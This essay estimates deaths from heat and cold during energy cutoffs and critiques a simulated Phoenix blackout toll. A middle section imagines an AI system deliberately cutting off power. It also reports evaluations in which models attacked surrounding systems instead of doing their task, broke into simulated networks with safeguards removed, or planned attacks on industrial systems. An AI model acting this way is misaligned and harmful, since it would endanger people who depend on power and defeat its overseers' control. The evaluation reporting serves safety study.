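The price studies show that people die from cold in homes well above freezing. A household trying to save money might let its living room cool from 20 to 18 °C or stop heating the bedroom. If changes this small can increase deaths across a country, deaths should begin to rise in the first days of a cutoff, mostly from heart and lung disease and mostly among people who were already ill.

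The studies are much less useful for estimating how many people would die without any heating. The 12,500 American deaths come to about 0.05 per 100,000 people a day when spread over five winter months and roughly 150 million people in gas-heated homes. Texas had about 3.5 excess deaths per 100,000 people without power in a cutoff of about two days. Some of the Texas deaths were due to failed medical care, but the difference is so large that the price effect gives only a very low minimum for deaths without heating.

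There is no good reason to expect that losing all heating would cause ten times as many deaths as losing a tenth of it, so the price effect cannot simply be scaled up. The first two degrees of cooling make a comfortable room chilly, while the last ten may make it too cold for a frail person to keep warm in bed. Nobody has measured how heating prices affect deaths in homes that cold, because people in rich countries rarely let their homes get that cold by choice.

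A household facing a high energy bill can choose where to cut back. It may heat only the room of a sick grandmother, or save the air conditioner for the hottest afternoons. The people who cut back most are often, though not always, those who can best tolerate the heat or cold. A cutoff removes these choices, so the same average fall in energy use would probably kill more people if it came from a cutoff than from a price rise.

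The error could also go the other way, because people with high bills may cut back on food and medicine for a whole winter, while a cutoff of a few days costs a family relatively little money. A cutoff of several months would leave people without energy and also short of food and medicine, since shops, wages and pharmacies depend on electricity too.

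## Simulations of a city-wide blackout during a heat wave

No large city has lost power for several days in heat as severe as Phoenix's in July, so researchers have simulated it. The best-known simulation, published by Stone and colleagues in 2023, estimates that a blackout during a five-day heat wave would kill about 13,250 people in Phoenix, nearly 1% of the city's population. Its indoor temperatures are believable, but one step in the calculation probably makes the Phoenix death toll far too high.

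### How the simulation works

For each city, Stone and colleagues listed the five-day periods between 1980 and 2009 when the daily average temperature was in the city's top 2.5%, and chose one towards the severe end. The chosen periods were in August 1995 for Atlanta, June 1994 for Detroit and July 2006 for Phoenix. A weather model recreated outdoor temperatures for each square kilometre, and a building model calculated how hot different types of houses and flats would get. Homes with central air conditioning stayed at 24 °C while the power was on.

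The researchers then filled the homes with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents who match the census in age, sex, race and income. Each resident followed the daily routine of a similar person from a national time-use survey. They went to work, drove and spent time outdoors when the power was on, but all stayed at home when it was off, because the researchers assumed that transport and workplaces would shut down too. Every home lost power for 48 hours, and power came back in stages over the next 72 hours.

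This gave each resident an hourly exposure, the average temperature of the places where they spent that hour. The available curves, from Gasparrini and colleagues, relate deaths to outdoor temperature, and no published curve relates deaths to this kind of exposure. Stone and colleagues therefore converted each person's exposure into an "analog" outdoor temperature, the airport temperature that would have given the same person the same exposure with the power on. They looked up the risk of death at that temperature on the city's curve and added up the risks for all residents.

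They estimated emergency department visits in the same way for Atlanta and Phoenix, but had no suitable curve for Detroit. The table gives five-day totals, with rates per 100,000 people in brackets.

| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 420,000 | 713,770 | 1,445,630 |
| Heat deaths, power on | 2 (0.5) | 107 (15) | 19 (1.3) |
| Heat deaths, power off | 6 (1.4) | 221 (31) | 13,250 (917) |
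| Emergency visits for heat, power on | 76 | – | 260 |
| Emergency visits for heat, power off | 12,540 | – | 816,570 |

With the power on, Detroit has by far the highest death rate, which Stone and colleagues attribute to its lack of air conditioning. Deaths also rise much faster with temperature in Detroit, by about 12% for each extra degree, compared with 1.3% in Atlanta.

Detroit's estimated heat deaths look high even without the blackout. At a normal death rate of around 1,000 per 100,000 a year, the city would have about 98 deaths in five days, so 107 heat deaths would more than double the total. Deaths in France roughly doubled in the worst week of August 2003, but the Detroit heat wave was not the most severe on the researchers' list.

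Atlanta's figures may be too low for the opposite reason. Its curve is almost flat, probably in part because nearly everyone there had air conditioning when the deaths occurred.

### Why the Phoenix figure is so high

Stone and colleagues describe the increase in deaths in Phoenix as "about 700%", but the rates they report, 1.3 and 917 per 100,000, differ by a factor of about 700. An increase of 700% would mean eight times as many deaths, or about 150 in total. The percentage seems to be wrong, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the deaths as approaching 1% of the population.

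At about 700 deaths per 100,000 people a year, Phoenix would normally have roughly 9.6 deaths per 100,000 in five days. The simulated rate of 917 heat deaths per 100,000 is about 95 times that. Adding the normal deaths gives a relative risk of about 96.

The paper gives the slope of the Phoenix curve as 0.0539 per °C, meaning that the natural logarithm of the relative risk rises by 0.0539 for each degree. The curve starts to rise at about 33 °C. To reach a relative risk of 96, the analog temperature would have to be higher than that by

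ln(96) ÷ 0.0539 ≈ 85 °C

This puts the analog temperature at about 118 °C, above the boiling point of water. That is a daily average, while the highest temperature ever recorded in Phoenix, on a single afternoon, is 50 °C. The analog temperature would have varied among residents, but if the slope is constant, some must have reached 118 °C for the average risk to be so high.

#### How the analog temperature magnifies heat

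The cause is a division. Stone and colleagues took ten days of simulated temperatures with the power on and fitted a straight line for each type of resident:

exposure = a + b × outdoor temperature

Here b is the number of degrees by which a person's exposure rises when it gets one degree hotter outside. Rearranging the line gives the analog temperature:

analog temperature = (exposure − a) ÷ b

For someone without air conditioning, b may be close to 1, so a blackout that makes them one degree hotter raises the analog temperature by about one degree. For someone whose house stays at 24 °C, b is small, because the weather affects them only when they go out. If a hypothetical person spends two hours a day outdoors and the rest in air conditioning, b is about 2 ÷ 24, or 0.083. Dividing by b multiplies the average rise in exposure in Phoenix by 12, from 6.4 °C to 77 °C. Adding this to a heat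 wave averaging about 38 °C gives an analog temperature of about 115 °C.

The paper doesn't list the fitted values of b, but a value near 0.08 would explain the death toll. The underlying problem is that the method relies on finding how hot it would have to be outside for a person with working air conditioning to get as hot as they would in a blackout. No realistic outdoor temperature would be high enough in a city where 99% of homes have central air conditioning.

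The estimate of 118 °C assumes that the curve continues at the same slope, 0.0539. The paper's supplement includes curves extrapolated beyond the original data, and if the Phoenix curve gets steeper there, the analog temperatures would be lower. But 0.0539 is already about twice the average slope between 33.3 and 40.6 °C, the range for which the paper gives a relative risk, and doubling it would still give an analog temperature of about 76 °C.

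The emergency visits provide a separate check because they come from a different curve. In Phoenix, the blackout multiplies visits by about 3,100. At that curve's slope of 0.179 per °C, this increase would require the analog temperature to rise by 45 °C, to more than 80 °C. In Atlanta, visits rise 165-fold, which would require a rise of about 17 °C, but average exposure there rose by only 2.2 °C.

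The measured effects of real outages have been much smaller. After the 2019 typhoon near Tokyo, Yamasaki and colleagues found that the effect of a hot day on ambulance journeys for heat illness was 2.3 times as large when a district used 20% less electricity. If the 20% drop meant that one home in five had no power, the effect in those homes would have been about eight times as large as normal. This estimate is crude, and the weather was milder than in Phoenix, though the heat was not very different from that in the Atlanta simulation.

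No published comment or correction seems to have addressed the magnification.

### Could so many people still die in Phoenix?

The Phoenix toll also needs checking against other evidence, because a faulty calculation can still give roughly the right answer. Stone and colleagues compare it with deaths among people without housing. In 2021, the county that includes Phoenix recorded 130 heat deaths among about 8,200 unhoused people, or 1,580 per 100,000. They note that this rate is of the same order of magnitude as their blackout estimate, but acknowledge that the deaths occurred over a whole warm season and that unhoused people may differ from other residents in health and in how used to heat they are.

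The difference in duration weakens the comparison considerably. Spread evenly over the five months from May to September, 1,580 deaths per 100,000 would be about 50 per 100,000 in five days, less than a sixteenth of the simulated rate. The rate in the worst five days would have been higher, because deaths cluster in the hottest weeks. The true death rate for the summer was probably lower than 1,580, because the figure of 8,200 is based on a count on a single night and more people than that are homeless at some point in a summer.

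The table applies this rate and two others to the population of Phoenix. The Chicago figure comes from *Hurricane-blackout-heatwave Compound Hazard Risk and Resilience in a Changing Climate* (Feng, Ouyang and Lin, 2020), which cites an estimate that a lack of air conditioning triples the risk of death in a heat wave.

| Assumption | Heat deaths per 100,000 in five days | Deaths in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
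| Simulation by Stone and colleagues | 917 | 13,250 |
| Same rate as unhoused people in 2021, averaged over five months | about 50 | about 750 |
| Total deaths five times normal, as in the Paris region on 12 August 2003 | about 38 | about 550 |
| Risk of death three times as high as with air conditioning, as in Chicago | about 23 | about 330 |

These are not forecasts, because the Parisians and Chicagoans were in less extreme heat and the unhoused people could go to air-conditioned public buildings. In the Phoenix simulation, the temperature rose to at least 43 °C every day and fell only to about 32 °C at night. Matei Georgescu, the paper's senior author, lived through the north-eastern blackout of 2003. In Fronteras Desk's *Blackout during Phoenix heat wave could kill thousands*, he points out that people in New York had no air conditioning either, but did not have to cope with 40 to 45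 °C.

The Hollywood Hills nursing home in Florida had a much higher death rate, with 12 deaths in about 150 beds, or 8%. If Phoenix's roughly 130,000 people over 65 died at that rate, the toll would be about 10,400, still below the simulated figure. But most people over 65 are far healthier than nursing home residents, and Hollywood Hills was an extreme case.

For scale, MAP Dashboard's *Why has Arizona's heat-related death rate increased tenfold in twenty years?* gives 645 heat deaths in 2023 for all of Maricopa County, which has about three times as many people as the city. That was a record, and nearly all of the county's homes had power.

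A toll of several hundred to a few thousand is therefore easier to defend than 13,250. The upper part of that range is a judgement rather than a calculation, because no population used to air conditioning has gone through such heat without it.

#### Behaviour and emergency care

Stone and colleagues list several reasons why fewer people might die than they estimate. The simulated residents never leave home, whereas in a local blackout many people could drive somewhere cooler. The simulation also leaves out any government response, such as evacuating the most vulnerable people or sending generators to cooling centres. However, they estimate that the existing cooling centres in each city would hold no more than 1% to 2% of its population.

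They also say the toll could be higher, because the curves come from years when emergency care was working normally. In a blackout, hospitals might have far more patients than they could treat. Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency department beds, so the simulated 816,570 visits would mean more than 50 patients per bed every day.

The simulation inflates visits in the same way as deaths, but the warning about hospitals does not depend on the exact number. A tenth as many visits would still bring Phoenix about 16,000 heat patients a day on top of its usual ones, though its hospitals might well cope with a hundredth as many. In Atlanta, the simulation gives about 2,500 heat patients a day for fewer than 2,000 beds, which would be a heavy load, but an emergency bed can normally serve several patients a day.

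### Trees, reflective roofs and a hotter climate

Stone and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping cities cooler during a blackout. In one simulation, trees shaded half of every street except interstate highways. In the other, every building had a roof that reflected 88% of the sunlight. The table compares both with a blackout in the city as it is.

| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
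| Change in deaths with street trees | −14% | −19% | −27% |
| Change in deaths with reflective roofs | −21% | −23% | −66% |
| Change in average exposure with street trees | −0.5 °C | −0.4 °C | −0.7 °C |
| Change in average exposure with reflective roofs | −0.6 °C | −0.6 °C | −1.3 °C |

The Phoenix result for roofs is another sign of the magnification. On the Phoenix curve, cooling people by 1.3 °C should reduce deaths by about 7%, while a 66% reduction requires the analog temperature to fall by about 20 °C. The 66% figure is therefore no more reliable than the death toll.

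Reflective roofs lowered exposure more than street trees in all three cities. This result comes from the weather and building models, so it does not depend on the death curves. The comparison may underrate trees because the simulation left out the shade they cast on buildings. However, it also assumed that trees always had plenty of water, which may be difficult to provide in Phoenix.

In Axios' *Heat wave and black out would hospitalize half of Phoenix residents* (2023), Stone argues that cities should invest in such measures as well as in a stronger grid, because nobody can fully protect a grid from storms and cyberattacks. Trees and roofs work without electricity, but they would help less in a long blackout than the percentages suggest, since a Phoenix home that is 1.3 °C cooler is still very hot.

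The researchers repeated the blackout simulation with heat waves projected under a very high emissions scenario. By the 2080s, simulated deaths were 93% higher in Atlanta, 281% higher in Detroit and 104% higher in Phoenix than in the same blackout today. These percentages depend on the same conversion to analog temperatures and may be equally unreliable.

### Other simulated blackouts

Feng and colleagues studied how often a long blackout and severe heat would coincide in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. They simulated 10,000 twenty-year periods of hurricanes, both in the climate of 1981–2000 and in the climate projected for 2081–2100 under very high emissions. For each hurricane, they modelled the damage to the power network, the repairs and the weather that followed. They defined a heat wave as a heat index above 40.6 °C.

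In the earlier climate, 14% of customers would lose power for more than five days at least once in twenty years, and 0.8% would also have more than five days of severe heat without power. In the later climate, those shares would be 44% and 15.5%. The model reproduced the outages after two real hurricanes fairly well, including Ike, which left about 63% of customers without power for more than five days.

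This study gives the share of people exposed, not the number of deaths, so it can't confirm or refute the Phoenix toll. But the long outage after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, when the heat index was close to the study's threshold, suggests the combination of heat and a long outage may already be less rare than 0.8% implies.

The Austin housing study did not use mortality curves, but like the three-city simulation, it indicates that losing power in severe heat would endanger people across most of a hot city. Both studies leave out much of what people would do to protect themselves. The conclusion that Phoenix would fare far worse than Atlanta or Detroit is also fairly secure, because Phoenix has the hottest weather and the largest rise in indoor heat exposure, but the size of the difference in deaths is uncertain.

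#### Winter

Simulations of winter blackouts have focused more on the grid and costs. *Impact of Climate Simulation Resolutions on Future Energy System Reliability Assessment* (2023) modelled a future Texas grid with more than 200,000 megawatts of renewable power. Blackouts were more frequent in summer but more severe in winter. The model did not include power stations breaking down in extreme cold, as happened in February 2021, so it may understate the winter risk.

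*A Valuation Framework for Customers Impacted by Extreme Temperature-Related Outages* (2024) links the health risk to people's exposure during an outage and gives each death a monetary value, so that planners can compare the benefits of different grid investments. The framework is not designed to predict the death toll in a particular city.

There seems to be no winter counterpart to the three-city study. Applying its method to cold would cause the same problem. A thermostat keeps a heated home near 20 °C whatever the weather, so exposure would again change little with outdoor temperature. Dividing by that small rate of change could convert the temperature of a chilly flat into an analog temperature far colder than any winter on Earth.

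## How climate, season and housing would shape the toll of a deliberate cutoff

In every outage with a known death toll, some help came from places that still had power. Repair crews drove to Houston after Hurricane Beryl, and people in Quebec moved in with relatives whose heating worked. If an AI system cut off energy on purpose and kept it off, there might be no place with power within reach. The death toll would then depend even more on climate, season and housing.

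### What a deliberate cutoff would change

A deliberate cutoff could cover several countries at once, last for months, slow repairs and return after each one. That would take away much of what kept past death tolls low. In a nationwide cutoff, for example, people couldn't keep warm by staying with relatives, whose homes would be just as cold.

Over several months, households run out of firewood, bottled gas and charged batteries. Pharmacies run out of heart medicine, and the neighbours who carry water upstairs get tired or fall ill. But people also learn to cope by finding stoves, moving in together and working out which room stays warmest.

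Repeated cutoffs with some power in between would probably kill fewer people than an unbroken cutoff of the same total length. Even a few hours of electricity a day helped people in Kyiv warm up. Such short periods of power do less to warm the building, because cold masonry takes much longer to heat.

Public evidence on what AI systems can do in this area is recent and indirect. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rates its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it has given any model that rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company plans for the possibility that people may misuse the model and that the model may take harmful actions nobody asked for. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding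 systems instead of solving their task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports newer results, from December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off the safeguards of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and both models broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which some models also planned attacks on industrial systems but did not carry them out.

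Human attackers have already tried to cut off power in winter. An attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 could have left about 500,000 people without electricity, and Britain and other European states blamed Russia for it, according to *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită pentru atacuri asupra infrastructurii esențiale*, a Romanian news report.

None of these tests measured whether a model could keep homes without energy for weeks while engineers worked to restore the supply. No published analysis of AI risk seems to estimate how many people would die of heat or cold in such a cutoff. The closest work is in research on global catastrophes. *Providing Non-food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) lists a coordinated computer virus among the possible causes of a worldwide electrical failure, along with solar storms and nuclear weapons. It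 discusses how people could keep warm afterwards, but doesn't estimate how many would be unable to.

### Five kinds of place

The danger depends largely on how far outdoor conditions are from what the body can bear, how much people rely on powered systems, how quickly homes heat up or cool down, and what people can do to stay cool or warm without the grid. The table compares five combinations of climate, season and housing under conditions typical of a bad hot or cold spell.

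| Place and season | Outdoor conditions | What people lose | Change indoors | What helps without a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot desert city, summer | 40–45 °C by day, about 30 °C at night, dry | Air conditioning in nearly every home | Large, within hours | Water on the skin, shade, basements |
| Humid tropics, hottest months | 30–40 °C, humid, with warm nights | Mostly fans | Small, as homes already follow the weather | Shade, rest, open windows, bathing |
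| Temperate city, summer heat wave | 35–40 °C for days or a week or two | Fans and some air conditioning | Small at first, then heat builds up | Shutters, night air, lower floors, visits |
| Cold city with piped heat, winter | −10 to −40 °C | Nearly all heating | Large, within one to three days | Warm clothes, shared rooms, leaving |
| Mild-winter region, leaky homes | 0–10 °C for months | Gas or electric heating, often modest already | Moderate, within a day | Warm clothes, bedding, one heated room |

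In a desert city like Phoenix, the hottest homes could approach temperatures that kill older women within six hours, but dry air makes evaporation a good way to cool down. A litre of water absorbs about 675 watt-hours as it evaporates, so evaporating a litre an hour from wet skin would remove almost seven times the heat a resting body produces. In practice, some of the water drips off and the hot air keeps adding heat. Wetting the skin made only a small difference to older adults in chamber trials. Cooling this way also takes a lot of water, and most taps depend on electric pumps, so stored water may be the most useful thing a desert household can have.

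Most people in the humid tropics have little cooling to lose, but losing even that could be dangerous. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2018 that only about 8% of the 2.8 billion people in the world's hottest regions had air conditioning. Dey Munshi, Kailasam and colleagues report in *Heatwave-Related Mortality Across Indian Cities Under Future Climate Scenarios* (2026) that India's worst heat usually comes between April and June but can occur at any time from March to September, and that the warmth of big cities adds 4 to 6 °C to night-time temperatures. A fan often makes such nights bearable, and nobody knows how many people would die without one. Few Indian cities have long records of heat deaths, so Dey Munshi and colleagues had to rely on yearly heatstroke deaths for the whole country.

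A cutoff would deprive temperate cities of more cooling now than in 2003, because more households have bought air conditioning. The worst heat there usually passes within a week or two, and many protective measures, such as closing shutters or checking on neighbours who live directly under the roof, need no electricity.

Cold cities on piped heat, such as Astana, are safe in winter because their homes are warm and their residents dress for the weather. After a cutoff, residents would still have warm clothes, such as fur coats, but their flats would cool. If a flat had a time constant of 95 hours, like the high-rise flat modelled in New York, it would cool from 20 °C to 0 °C in about 56 hours at −25 °C outdoors and in about 39 hours at −40 °C.

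The World's *Winter in Siberia* (2013) mentions two villages near Yakutsk that lost heating for several days at about −50 °C after pipes burst. It gives no death toll, and the villagers had a heated city nearby. If the city had been cold too, people in buildings without chimneys would have had to find a place with stoves within days.

Homes rarely freeze in regions with mild winters. When it is 8 °C outdoors, a light, leaky house with a time constant of 20 hours cools from 18 to 12 °C in about 18 hours, then stays a little above the outdoor temperature for the rest of the winter. Many healthy people live like that, but old and very ill people can die of hypothermia at temperatures as high as 22 to 24 °C, according to the New York study *Burden and Risk Factors for Cold-Related Illness and Death*.

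Researchers disagree about whether people in mild climates cope worse with cold. According to the New York study, some find more cold deaths where winters are mild and blame cool homes and thin clothing, while others find no difference and suspect errors in adjusting for season. *Climate vulnerability factors for temperature-related respiratory mortality*, which covers 2008 to 2021, gives some support to the first view. It found that cold affected respiratory deaths more than heat did, and suggests that people in warm climates are better adapted to heat than to cold.

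People die of cold in Bangladesh, a warm country where few homes have heating. *Developing a Cold-Related Mortality Database in Bangladesh* counted 1,249 cold deaths reported in online newspapers for the winters of 2009 to 2021. Most occurred on days when the temperature never rose above 21 °C. About half of those who died were children, and a fifth were older people. Among women, the main cause of death was burns from fires lit outdoors for warmth. In a population of about 160 million, the count comes to less than 0.1 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so newspapers must have missed nearly all the deaths from heart and lung disease.

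### Why people can hold out longer against cold

In the cold, a body only has to keep enough of the heat it produces. Clothes and blankets help as long as they stay dry, and people can keep adding more, whereas in the heat they can remove only what they are wearing.

People sharing a room can warm it with their body heat. Ten resting people give off about 1,000 watts. If the room loses 50 watts per degree through its walls and window, and heating the fresh air they need might take another 60 watts per degree, they would keep it about 9 °C warmer than its surroundings. The gain would be 20 °C if heat escaped only through the walls and window. Even with fresh air, ten people could raise a room from 0 °C to 9 °C without any fuel.

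Abdelkhaliq and colleagues suggest going further by moving families into fewer buildings and bringing insulation from the empty ones. People would sleep several to a bed under layers of blankets, on mattresses stuffed with insulating material instead of springs. The researchers estimate that these measures together could match a high-performance sleeping bag, some of which are rated to −20 °C. Nobody has tested this with frail people, who produce less heat than the healthy adults such ratings are based on. A warm bed also doesn't protect the lungs from cold air, or an old person's heart when they get up at night. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues expect that some cold areas would need to be evacuated even with these measures.

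Fires make it possible to stay through a long winter, but they also kill people. The World Health Organization attributes roughly three million deaths a year to smoke from household fuels. Two to three billion people use such fuels, which implies a rate of more than 100 deaths per 100,000 users a year. Most of these deaths follow years of breathing smoke, so one winter would cause far fewer, but carbon monoxide and house fires can kill on the first night. A stove with a proper flue avoids much of the danger, and it is safer to install one before a crisis than during it.

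No device as simple as a stove protects people from extreme humid heat. Near a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a fan or wet cloth hardly helps. People can still go underground or lie in water cooler than their skin, if they have any. Weather stations have recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C at only a handful of places, mostly around the Persian Gulf and in the Indus valley, and usually for only an hour or two.

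Milder humid heat lasts much longer. Parts of South Asia and the Gulf coast can have afternoon wet-bulb temperatures of 28 to 30 °C for weeks, which may kill a frail person. A few cool rooms with their own power could protect a district's most vulnerable people on the worst days of a humid summer, but in a cold winter every occupied building needs some warmth for months.

### Three death rates for ten million people

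The table applies the death rates from the Texas power cuts, the French heat wave and the simulated blackout in Phoenix to a hypothetical cutoff affecting ten million people.

| Source of the rate | What it covers | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2021 | One week of frost, with about two days without power | 3.5 | 350 |
| France, August 2003 | 20 days of severe heat, with the power on | about 25 | about 2,500 |
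| Phoenix, simulated | Five days of desert heat, with at least two days without power | 917 | about 92,000 |

In a rich country, roughly 90,000 out of every ten million people die in an ordinary year. At the rate simulated for Phoenix, about as many would die in five days. That rate is probably far too high, given the flaw in the simulation. In the same population, the rate for unhoused people in Phoenix would give about 5,000 deaths, and the rate for people without air conditioning in Chicago about 2,300.

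All three rates come from unusually severe weather, which doesn't last for three months, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful three-month toll. It would turn the Texan 350 into about 4,600 and the Phoenix 92,000 into 1.7 million, or one person in six.

Multiplying the first week's deaths by the number of weeks can also overstate the toll, because fewer of the people most at risk remain alive each week. If 50,000 of the ten million were so frail that each had a 10% chance of dying in any week without heating, about 5,000 would die in the first week. Multiplying by 13 weeks gives 65,000 deaths, more than the whole group. If the risk stayed at 10% for those still alive, about 37,000 would die over the 13 weeks, and fewer if relatives took some of them in.

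Multiplying could also underestimate the toll. Most Texans had power again before their homes had cooled completely, and their shops soon had food. By the second month of a cutoff, people who were healthy at the start might be thin, ill or worn out. A hungry person has less fuel for shivering, and pneumonia spreads easily among ten people in one room. Prolonged heat also wears people down, as it did in France in 2003.

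Nobody has measured the net result of these effects. Planners would do better to estimate the toll one bad week at a time, based on that week's weather, fuel, food and number of frail people.

### Would a long blackout kill most people?

The most alarming claims about long blackouts come from American debates about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. The EMP Commission (2017), an official panel, warned Congress of a "potentially imminent and existential threat" of such an attack from North Korea.

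The most quoted figure, that 90% of Americans would die within a year, appeared in the novel *One Second After*. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a House hearing in July 2008 at which Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the novel's plot. The commission's chairman, William Graham, accepted the figure as being in the right range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the country's population at the time.

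James Woolsey, a former CIA director, repeated the claim at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2015. Power Magazine reported that he cited one estimate of 90% and another of two thirds. He attributed the deaths to hunger, lack of water and social disruption, and did not mention heat or cold.

Graham takes the number of people a country could feed without modern industry and counts everyone else as dead. Other researchers dispute how much food there would be. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues, from the same group, expect infectious disease to be the largest source of additional deaths. But both papers describe what is technically possible. The second assumes countries cooperate and leaves economics and politics to later work, so it doesn't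 show that most people would survive.

Engineers also disagree about how much of the grid would fail. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, predicted milder damage from EMP, but OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) argues that the institute assumed too weak an attack. This dispute has little bearing on how many people would die once the power was off.

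Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, gives some idea of the share of deaths due to exposure. Franconi and colleagues note that the island went 328 days without full power. Nearly half of its electricity customers still had none at the end of December. The official estimate is 2,975 excess deaths in about six months among some 3.3 million people, or 90 per 100,000. At that rate, a population of ten million would have about 9,000. The estimate includes deaths from the storm itself and from failed medical care, so exposure caused only some of them. The island also received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and its winters are warm.

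During the siege of Leningrad in the winter of 1941–42, most homes had no working heating, electricity or running water, and temperatures fell below −30 °C. Hundreds of thousands of people died, and historians attribute most of the deaths to starvation. Cold must have hastened many of these deaths, because starving people cannot keep warm, but no one can now say how many people would have survived on the same rations in heated rooms.

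Lowell Wood, a physicist on the EMP Commission, told Congress that Americans in a year-long blackout would have nothing "except what we had in the country in the 1880s". About 50 million people lived in the United States then. They had no electric heating or cooling and got through the winters with wood and coal stoves. A modern flat without a chimney would be harder to heat in a blackout than a farmhouse of that time.

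Many people still live in a similar way. The World Bank cites a 2014 figure of almost three billion people who relied on wood, coal, charcoal or animal waste for cooking and heating, though the number has since fallen. Billions also have no air conditioning. Their survival shows that a population can live without powered heating and cooling if its homes, fuel supply and habits suit the climate. People who suddenly lost both would not have those advantages.

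Exposure would therefore probably account for a small share of the deaths in the bleakest forecasts, perhaps a few percent. Even the inflated Phoenix rate is about a hundredth of the 90% claim. The exception would be a very cold city with no fuel to burn that people couldn't leave, where cold alone might kill a large part of the population before hunger did.

### What protects people without a grid

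Better buildings protect people without requiring them to do anything during a cutoff. Franconi and colleagues estimated how deaths in a week-long outage would change if existing houses met the Passive House standard. In their simulations, heat deaths fell by 96% in Houston and 27% in Minneapolis, and cold deaths fell by 69% in Houston and 36% in Minneapolis. These figures are rough because the researchers applied curves relating deaths to outdoor temperature to indoor temperatures. They consider the changes more reliable than the totals. Even a very good house would be cold after a month without heating in a Minneapolis winter.

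Because insulation can also trap heat, bringing houses in Portland, Oregon, up to the 2021 code increased simulated heat deaths by 8%. Shutters, awnings and windows that open safely at night would reduce this risk and cost much less than rebuilding a wall.

For people already in poor housing, the first day or two matter most. A neighbour with a list of who lives alone, who cannot manage the stairs and who depends on medical equipment can reach them before the telephone network is back. The list is most useful if there is already a room nearby with a safe stove in a cold city, or a cool room on a low floor with stored water in a hot one. Battery-powered carbon monoxide alarms protect households that try to heat their own homes.

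Relief supplies need to include fuel as well as food. The World Bank notes that aid agencies often deliver food without enough fuel to cook it. In a winter cutoff, people would also need that fuel to boil drinking water and keep one room warm.
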